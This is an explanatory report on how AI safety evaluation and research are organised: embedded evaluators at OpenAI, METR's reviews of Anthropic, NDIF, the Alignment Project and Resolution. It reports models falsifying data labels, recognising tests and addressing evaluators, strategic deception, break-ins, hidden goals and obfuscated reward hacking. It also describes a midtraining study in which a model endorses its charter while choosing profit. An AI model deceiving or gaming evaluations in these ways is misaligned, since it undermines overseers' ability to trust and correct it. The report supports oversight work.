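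### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo started as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that handles a project's money and legal status. In December 2024 it was still looking for recurring seven-figure donations, and it wrote that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). On 20 January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation.

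Apollo Research (2026) gave growing demand as the main reason. It expected frontier AI safety to become a large market, and thought a nonprofit would struggle to supply enough research and testing to meet that demand. It also argued that safety tools were far behind what the risks required, and that a company could grow to the necessary size more easily.

A separate product team at Apollo is building tools to monitor and control AI agents, starting with agents that write code. Venture investors are funding this work through a round led by 50Y, while philanthropy still supports Apollo's governance work and some of its research. Apollo is first seeking customers among the companies furthest ahead in developing or using agents, which could include those whose models it evaluates. It would then have a conflict of interest, because a harsh evaluation could lose it a sale, while a finding that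 a company monitors its agents badly would help Apollo sell a monitor.

To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", and will reserve a second if the board grows to six. Mission directors must be independent of Apollo and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke publicly about the company's loss of safety staff. The other two directors can outvote him. Apollo announced no veto for mission directors, though it said it was working on further safeguards.

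Apollo was more careful about the assets that donors had paid for. It hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit, then bought it at that price. It had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but said the remaining money would go towards the original mission.

### The case for working inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research had three days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and could see the model's chain of thought on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

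Google's Gemini 4 Argon posed a similar problem. It misbehaved much less than earlier Gemini models, but its output referred to being tested much more often and at one point included the words "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

More time with the finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that final tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A model can also cause harm while only its developer is using it, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, and a test of the model cannot show, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every internal use.

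Apollo proposes embedded assessment as a remedy, in which outside researchers work inside the company with access to internal models and systems. They can study records of ordinary work, where a model has fewer signs that it is being tested. Apollo accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs, but an outside group can specialise in studying scheming, compare several companies, and vouch for a conclusion without revealing the secrets behind it. Apollo says this works only if such reviews become normal across the industry.

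Anthropic's experience suggests that just preparing for an outside review can help a company find incidents it had missed. The company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found the three Claude break-ins it disclosed in July 2026. While assembling transcripts in August for METR's review, it discovered a set that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

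### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is more limited. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

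Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months inside the company. They will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
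- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI has agreed to provide unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. Testing specific claims is sensible because the evidence can show that a claim is false, whereas a general verdict that a model is "safe" is hard to disprove.

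METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will decide what to look for. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December, which the two organisations intend to follow with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

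Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will use the company's own platform to study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training. They will publish some of what they learn, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which is a fair description. Goodfire sells this kind of service, has Anthropic as an investor, and had discussed selling itself to OpenAI but reportedly declined. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak substitute for an independent check.

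### Access, disputes and conflicts of interest

Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It will also see raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests and a large number of transcripts. It can request more, but OpenAI decides what to grant, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

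Critics are most concerned about access to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can point assessors to problems they would otherwise miss. If Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could deter the employees with the most to say, especially after the October dismissals. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that such work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

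Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's records. If it could not see those records and OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company decide whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

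Transluce takes disagreements to its contact at OpenAI first. It can then raise them with the company's executives and with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it can also approach directly if necessary. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce can therefore bypass the managers whose work it is assessing, but no body outside OpenAI's own structure can settle a dispute.

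Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has rules for all its assessors on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which are meant to limit how freely people move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates.

Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also allows an evaluator's donors to hold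 undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Cooling-off periods could close the first gap if they are long enough and cover job offers made during an assessment, but they would not address donors' undisclosed stakes.

### Who can change the report

A company's influence over publication varies a lot between reviews. Developers had more control over some of METR's earlier work than OpenAI now has over Apollo and Transluce. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this in a note on its independence at the top of the account.

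METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act outside their developers' control. The companies could redact confidential information but had no right to approve the report. But they could leave the project without public notice, so a company with something to hide could have avoided both the findings and the embarrassment of a public withdrawal.

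| Review | What the evaluators could use | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model, its raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire | Approval of the whole text |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could disclose |
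| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A few models, alignment tests and transcripts | Redaction of non-public information, and no published results on internal-only models |

Under the last restriction in the table, Transluce cannot publish what it learns about models that OpenAI has not released. This removes much of what the public could gain from inside access, because one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators is that a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI could still act on the results, since the Safety and Security Committee will see them, but outsiders will not know whether it should have acted.

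Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time for the company to fix problems before publication. Security researchers allow the same time, since publishing an unrepaired weakness helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company's safety argument is wrong, because publication could be held back until after the model's release.

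### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review shows that a veto does not necessarily prevent criticism. Anthropic had argued at length in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The argument is built from eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

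Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited ability stops being a protection as models improve, so unless the other parts of the argument get stronger, the same reasoning could lead to the opposite conclusion about a later model.

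Anthropic could have stopped publication or removed any passage, but did neither. METR changed some wording and clarified some points after hearing from the company, but kept all its conclusions. The review was also fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could examine the company's reasoning but not look for evidence the company had left out.

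Even this limited access changed METR's assessment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had also assessed five passages that Anthropic was withholding from a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. An outside reviewer who sees the withheld text can at least tell the public whether the company had a good reason to remove it.

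METR agreed to do the October review before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, which promise much broader access. The November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives an idea of what such access allows. Anthropic shared extensive internal data with METR as well as the private report. The company could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

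METR, an outside reviewer with good access, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it also thought, inconveniently for the company, that Anthropic's models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research by mid-July. NPR reports that METR's findings about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work worried researchers and led to calls for regulation.

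### The price of access

Bak-Coleman argues that the promise of future access can influence an evaluation, and that AEF-1 cannot prevent this. An evaluator who expects a harsh report to end the relationship has a reason to soften it, even if the company never makes a threat. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who co-founded the company under review and receives a generous job offer from it during the evaluation. The evaluator also worries about never being invited back, and decides to give a favourable report.

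METR and Apollo do not seem to have avoided unwelcome conclusions in exchange for access. METR published serious criticism of Anthropic while the company held a veto. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and had earlier reported that a version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. But this evidence is biased, because the public sees only the reviews that companies allowed to appear. Readers also cannot see which questions an evaluator decided not to ask.

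METR also needs the companies' money less than Apollo does. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million, which pays for staff and computing power but does not entitle it to see a training run. Companies also have legitimate reasons to be selective about whom they let in. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

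There is a strong case for giving evaluators inside access to study training, internal use and monitoring, since testing the finished model cannot answer questions about these. The objection that such access makes evaluators dependent on the company is equally strong, but it applies mainly when the company can withdraw access because it dislikes the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, whatever the evaluator concluded, would remove some of the pressure on evaluators, and having a regulator or another outside body choose them would remove more of it.

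OpenAI's pilots do not yet offer that protection. Transluce and OpenAI have not settled the details of the broader assessment they plan to begin in early 2027, so Transluce may have to judge OpenAI's alignment tests while still negotiating for the access it needs to examine them properly.

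## University research with shared computing and pooled funds: NDIF and the Alignment Project

Most university groups have no agreement to work inside a frontier developer, so they study open-weight models. The largest of these are hard to run. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights that take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than ten 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Renting eleven such chips at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $240,000 a year running continuously. A group that needs the model for a few minutes a day would waste nearly all of that money, and a group that rents by the hour has to load the weights again each time.

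Many researchers therefore choose much weaker models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) looked at the largest open-weight model used in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, although better open models were already available. Cost is probably not the only reason, because small models are also easier to understand.

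### One experiment on a shared model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a publicly funded US service that keeps large open-weight models loaded so that many researchers can experiment on the same copy. Users write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope gives outsiders ready-made features for models of up to 27 billion parameters, whereas NDIF gives them access to a running model that may be much larger.

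In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the user gives the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 the prompt "The truth is the". The user picks three neurons in a layer near the middle of the model, then writes one instruction that sets each neuron to 10 at the last word of the prompt and another that marks the model's output for saving. Changing the neurons reverses the meaning of the output, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

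NNsight records these instructions as a graph before the model runs. The graph lists each operation and the point where it connects to the model's own computation. If the user sets "remote=True", NNsight sends the graph to NDIF. The server runs the prompt through the model, carries out the user's operations at the right points, and stores the values the user marked. The user's computer then fetches them. A researcher who wants activations, for example to train a probe, marks a layer's output for saving in the same way.

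NDIF sends only the saved values back to the user. Petals, an older system, spreads a model over volunteers' computers, but a user who wants to change an activation has to download it, change it and send it back. In a test of such changes, NDIF was much faster than Petals. It was also faster than a university-style computing cluster for models of 3 billion parameters or more, because the cluster has to load the model first and NDIF already has it loaded.

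Users can safely share one copy of a model because each user's graph affects only that user's run and does not change the stored weights. Anthropic built an internal system called Garçon for its large models in 2021, but Garçon lets researchers run any code, so each researcher needs a separate copy. A company with many chips can provide those copies more easily than a university can.

### What NDIF has and what it lacks

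The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for NDIF, and described the access it would provide as "currently unavailable in academia". Most of NDIF's computing comes from DeltaAI, a machine at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The models NDIF features on its site range from GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, to Llama 3.1 405B, and users can request others, including versions saved partway through training. The idea has spread to Germany, where the NDIF team gave technical advice for *eDIF* (2025), a feasibility study for a European service.

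NDIF lists 32 papers that used the service, though a well-equipped group could have run many such experiments on its own chips. The strongest case for a shared service is research on models that few groups can load at all, such as independent checks of companies' findings. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that Claude models can sometimes detect when researchers insert a concept into their activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes an outsider's attempt to reproduce this on Llama, an open model. The author inserted the concepts "love" and "all caps" at layer 84 of 126, at five strengths, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The author expected a weaker effect with some positive results, but the finding did not replicate.

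This is useful evidence about Llama, but it does not refute Lindsey, because Claude may have an ability that Llama lacks. An outsider would have to repeat the experiment on Claude to settle that, and NDIF has no closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same design without revealing their weights, since users submit experiments and receive only the values they request. A company would still have to limit those values, because enough activations could reveal a lot about a model. The obstacle seems to be mainly commercial, and NDIF cannot remove it with a US research grant.

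### The Alignment Project

NDIF also does not pay salaries. The Alignment Project, UK AISI's fund for outside researchers, does, and it can also provide advice from the institute's staff. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists over £27 million for more than 60 projects in the first round, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon; public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia; philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences; and several investment funds. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon and Anthropic would provide computing.

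UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, and 60 won grants. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute's own researchers, called Research Sponsors, reviewed the short initial applications. They judged whether each was relevant, feasible, new and of practical use, and whether the team could deliver it. They then helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a Selection Board made the final decisions.

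Separating the sponsors from the panel is a sensible protection against favouritism, but it came late in the selection process. Government researchers did most of the selecting, since they eliminated about 700 applications in the first review and the second review eliminated only 41.

UK AISI recommended projects of 6 to 24 months for Alignment Project grants, so a grant can pay a doctoral student for only part of a degree. Recipients own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free licence that it can pass on to others. Limits on publication depend on the funder and the project. A start-up that takes venture capital through the scheme may face more limits than a university with a government grant.

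### Do the companies set the agenda?

OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process. The dates support this for the first round, since applications closed in September 2025 and OpenAI joined publicly in February 2026. Its money then allowed the fund to support more proposals that reviewers had already approved. OpenAI had much less say over these grants than over its own Superalignment grants of 2023.

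Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, so the dates do not rule out their influence. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. UK AISI has not published those scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company used this right or whether it changed a result.

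Some of the fund's advisers, who guide its research focus, also have ties to companies. UK AISI names seven advisers, including Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who sits on OpenAI's board. Advisers with ties to frontier developers are a minority, and the others include Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

The research list is better evidence. UK AISI wrote it and says it deliberately favoured areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates. The awards fund work well outside what a company lab usually does. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability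 distribution, which would make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

So the companies probably did not steer the first round towards their own projects. Indirect influence is harder to rule out, because a fund that wants its corporate backers to return has a reason to avoid research that would embarrass them, even if nobody asks it to. But at least one project's results are somewhat uncomfortable for the companies.

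### Testing a method that companies use

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), supported by the Alignment Project, examines a method that frontier developers have adopted in some form. In alignment midtraining, developers train a model on many documents about the values or rules it should follow, after its general training and before it learns to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation the model will meet, so developers hope these values will guide it in the others.

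The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, invented a world of trading ships in which the model reads about five ships and a route and chooses which ship to send. One set of midtraining documents described dispatchers who follow a charter with seven rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, such as when the cheapest ship also obeyed the charter. They tested it on cases where the motives conflicted, such as a choice between a cheap ship that broke a rule and one that obeyed the charter but cost 50% more.

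After midtraining on 190 million tokens about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed it only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on documents about profit chose the profitable ship 92% of the time. This fell to 46% when the researchers replaced the same number of fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the charter.

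In ordinary conversation, the model that had switched to pursuing profit still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it. A developer who asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

Another experiment tested rules that midtraining covered but fine-tuning did not. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. The improved rate is still unreliable, and the gain shrank when the researchers removed examples of the rules in action and left only descriptions. The smaller gain matters because the method's most ambitious use is to teach behaviour that nobody can demonstrate.

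The effect of midtraining also depended on the training that followed. In a version of Google's Gemma 4, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the profitable ship.

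These results come from an artificial task, and the general assistant training was much lighter than a company's would be. Fuller training might make the values more or less stable. Baines and colleagues say that they worked from the best public understanding of the method and that companies may well do it differently. A company could reply that its own version works better, but outsiders could check that only if it published its data and training procedure. Companies could still run the experiment's test themselves by adding a small number of conflicting examples and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes while its stated values stay the same.

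### A research agenda written together

Researchers also share ideas across sectors without a grant. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 paper by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, lists problems the field still has to solve. Its authors included Lindsey of Anthropic; Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind; Tom McGrath of Goodfire; David Bau of Northeastern, who leads NDIF; and Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Sharkey was at Apollo Research and later moved to Goodfire, which now lists the paper among its own research.

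The agenda covers three kinds of problem: improving the methods, applying them to practical goals, and dealing with the social and political questions the work raises. Among other things, it calls for better ways to check an explanation, for example with models whose true mechanism the researchers already know. Researchers have since run such checks on sparse autoencoders and on the transcoders used in circuit tracing, with the disappointing results described earlier.

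Such a list helps a doctoral student or a funder find questions that company researchers also consider important, but it doesn't commit anyone to work on them. Nanda's and Lindsey's teams have both changed direction since the paper appeared, so university groups that planned around the companies' earlier priorities can't count on the companies to continue that work.

### From a government team to a nonprofit

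In June 2026 researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Sequent. The founders include Geoffrey Irving, Murfet and Hoogland. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because, Irving writes in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a start-up had already taken the first name. Irving, previously UK AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and helped to develop RLHF. Murfet gave up a tenured university post in mathematics to work on alignment at Timaeus. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. One of its researchers is a co-author of the midtraining study.

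Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants reasons to expect that it will be safe. Its founders think that company research mostly reacts to problems and rarely explains when a fix will stop working. They plan to combine several theories. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge a question too hard to answer alone. A mathematical proof might show that honest argument is the best strategy, but the proof is little use if training never leads the systems to that strategy. The researchers therefore also need a theory of what training can produce. They do not expect to prove that a real neural network is safe, and they say that all of their approaches could fail.

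The founders give two reasons for not joining a company. The first is that they "might need to yell". If they find that alignment is harder than people hope, they can say so more loudly from outside. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October makes this argument more persuasive, whatever the truth of that dispute. The second is that they think company safety teams have settled on too few approaches, most of them experimental, and that urgent work on current models would draw newcomers away from anything else. Irving held the opposite view when he left Google DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls his earlier belief that most worthwhile safety research belonged inside the companies "a bad take", and partly blames his "AI lab blinders".

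They make no comparable case against government. Irving left UK AISI for family reasons, calls it his favourite job so far, and thinks technical staff there can influence policy unusually directly. His account does suggest that a nonprofit has the practical advantage of focus. By the end, about 20% of his advisory work was on alignment and the rest was on the institute's other subjects, whereas Resolution can work on alignment alone.

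Resolution also has far more money for this than the government team did. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The Alignment Project's £27 million, shared among 60 projects, is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its donation, so this one nonprofit secured up to four times as much. The grant decision took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also supported six of the people who built NDIF. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive as calling the grant its biggest yet for technical AI safety.

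The drawbacks of this speed are that Resolution depends on one funder for now and, as its founders admit, may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could start other groups. They do not plan to train early-career people, which leaves that job to universities and to schemes such as the Anthropic Fellows Program. UK AISI has lost several of the people behind the Alignment Project. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February, the UK government promised a second round for the summer. By August, UK AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It has not linked this to the departures.

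Resolution isn't fully independent of the companies either. It plans to automate much of its research with tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and it expects that developers may withhold their strongest models from groups without excellent security. It also hopes for many donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Resolution stayed outside the companies so that it could criticise them, but under these plans it would rely on them for its main research tools and, if the donations arrive, on their success for part of its income.

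## How corporate, academic and nonprofit research compare

Resolution chose to stay outside the companies, while most academics cannot get access to them. The table compares these outside groups with the corporate labs and the evaluators. Its last column lists who can withhold results, whether or not they have done so.

| Group | Aim | Who pays | Models studied | What it releases | Who can stop publication |
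|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Make Claude safe and explain its behaviour | The company | Claude, including unreleased versions | Papers, system cards, some software | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Make sure AGI "goes well" | Google | Gemini and Gemma | Papers, Gemma models, Gemma Scope | Google |
| OpenAI | Align its own future systems | The company | GPT models and small research models | Papers, some code | OpenAI |
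| Goodfire | Debug and design models | Investors and clients | Clients' models and open-weight ones | Papers | Goodfire |
| Guide Labs | Build models that explain themselves | Investors | Its own | Papers | Guide Labs |
| Lexsi Labs | Make models explainable and controllable | Its parent company | Open-weight models and its own | Papers, code, models | Lexsi Labs and its parent |
| AE Studio | Try neglected ideas | Consulting income and grants | Mostly small models it trains | Papers | AE Studio |
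| Apollo Research | Detect scheming | Investors and donors | Frontier models, with permission | Evaluations | Developers can redact confidential information |
| METR | Assess catastrophic risks | Donors | Frontier models, with permission | Reviews and risk reports | Developers, with powers from redaction to veto |
| NDIF and its users | Study large open models | The US government | Open-weight models | Papers, free software | The researchers |
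| Alignment Project | Fund outside research | Governments, companies, philanthropies | Varies by project | Papers | Varies by funder and project |
| Resolution | Find reasons to expect safety in advance | Coefficient Giving | Mainly theory | Papers | Resolution |

Every group here that studies unreleased frontier models either belongs to the developer or gives the developer some power over what it publishes. Researchers who use NDIF can publish what they like, but they can only study open models through it.

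Access to internal records and computing power affects what each kind of group does best. Companies have both, which they used for work such as Gemma Scope and Google's report on its misplaced training penalty. Outside researchers have done some of the most useful checking, including the MIT study of sparse autoencoders and METR's reviews of Anthropic.

### Eighty papers from three companies

To find out which subjects companies work on, Delaney and colleagues looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for titles containing safety terms. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at the company. They assigned each of the 80 papers to a single subject, mostly based on its title and abstract.

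Of the papers, 39% were about human feedback, 24% about mechanistic interpretability, 13% about robustness (how well a system copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs) and 11% about testing models for dangerous properties. The other seven subjects had 11 papers between them, and two of the seven had none: the risks of many AI systems interacting, and "control", which limits the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned.

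Those zeros are partly a result of the method. Google DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a test suite for cooperation between AI systems, but the search missed it because the title contained none of the search terms. The count also leaves out blog posts and unpublished work. This probably makes robustness underrepresented, since a paper on defending a model can also help attackers.

Delaney and colleagues attribute companies' research choices to three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Work on human feedback serves all three because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult customers, less likely to produce illegal material such as hate speech, and much more helpful. But these incentives mainly favor methods that are ready to use, such as RLHF. Debate, which Resolution has taken up with philanthropic money, may need years of research, so companies have less reason to pay for it.

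Companies have mixed incentives to do interpretability research. Good results impress the engineers they want to hire, but few customers notice them. The results could help a company comply with rules on explainable decisions, but they could also encourage governments to pass such rules by making them practical. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which may reflect its own history and values more than incentives shared by all three companies.

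Companies also have a reason to design their own safety tests, because regulators increasingly ask for them. A company that writes its own test can make it easy to pass. Paying an outside firm to write the test only partly solves this problem, since the firm may expect more work if its tests are lenient.

### A forecast about misaligned models

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three subjects. The first was the interaction of many AI systems, where it is hard to say whose product caused a failure. The second was safety by design, the search for new kinds of AI whose safety would be easier to establish. The third was "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour.

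Their reasons for the last forecast were sensible. News that a company had built a deceptive AI could alarm the public. A company that has documented how its models can fail may find it harder to defend against a negligence claim. And because these models are simpler than the best commercial ones, companies can learn little from them about improving products.

Companies have still published research on misaligned models. In 2025 Anthropic traced the internal computation of a model it had trained to exploit reward models' biases, and in 2026 it used another misaligned model to test a tool that turns activations into sentences. It also had researchers look for a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. In OpenAI's research on obfuscated reward hacking, training taught models to hide their intentions.

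So the forecast was wrong about Anthropic and at least partly wrong about OpenAI, although Delaney and colleagues had allowed for an exception at Anthropic because its researchers had pioneered the method. They seem to have underestimated how useful these models are for testing safety tools. When researchers have put a hidden goal into a model, they know the right answer and can check whether a tool finds it. Delaney and colleagues also left the values of companies' staff and leaders out of their analysis, and these may have mattered. The subject's share of research could still be small, though, since a few prominent papers are not enough to measure it.

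The forecast about safety by design has been more accurate. OpenAI's sparse models are easier to understand than ordinary ones, but they are still standard neural networks, and nobody has proved that they are safe. Resolution does much of the more theoretical work.

Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to do more on control if outsiders showed it was promising. OpenAI's internal monitoring system fits this prediction, but the Hugging Face break-in probably did more to prompt the system than any outside paper did.

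### Companies and universities by citations

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that compares companies with universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six US universities. Strauss and colleagues used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a broad subject that includes bias, privacy and security as well as alignment.

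Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit. If two of a paper's ten authors work at OpenAI and the paper has 100 citations, OpenAI gets 0.2 of a paper and 20 citations. The table gives the results for all generative AI research, with the two most-cited universities as examples.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
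| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

These figures are approximate, since the study gives lower paper totals elsewhere (1,272 for the companies and 3,140 for the universities), but the companies' lead is too large for the discrepancy to matter. On safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Even after accounting for differences in subject, a company paper's chance of being among the most-cited 1% was as high as about 9%, compared with less than 2% for a university paper.

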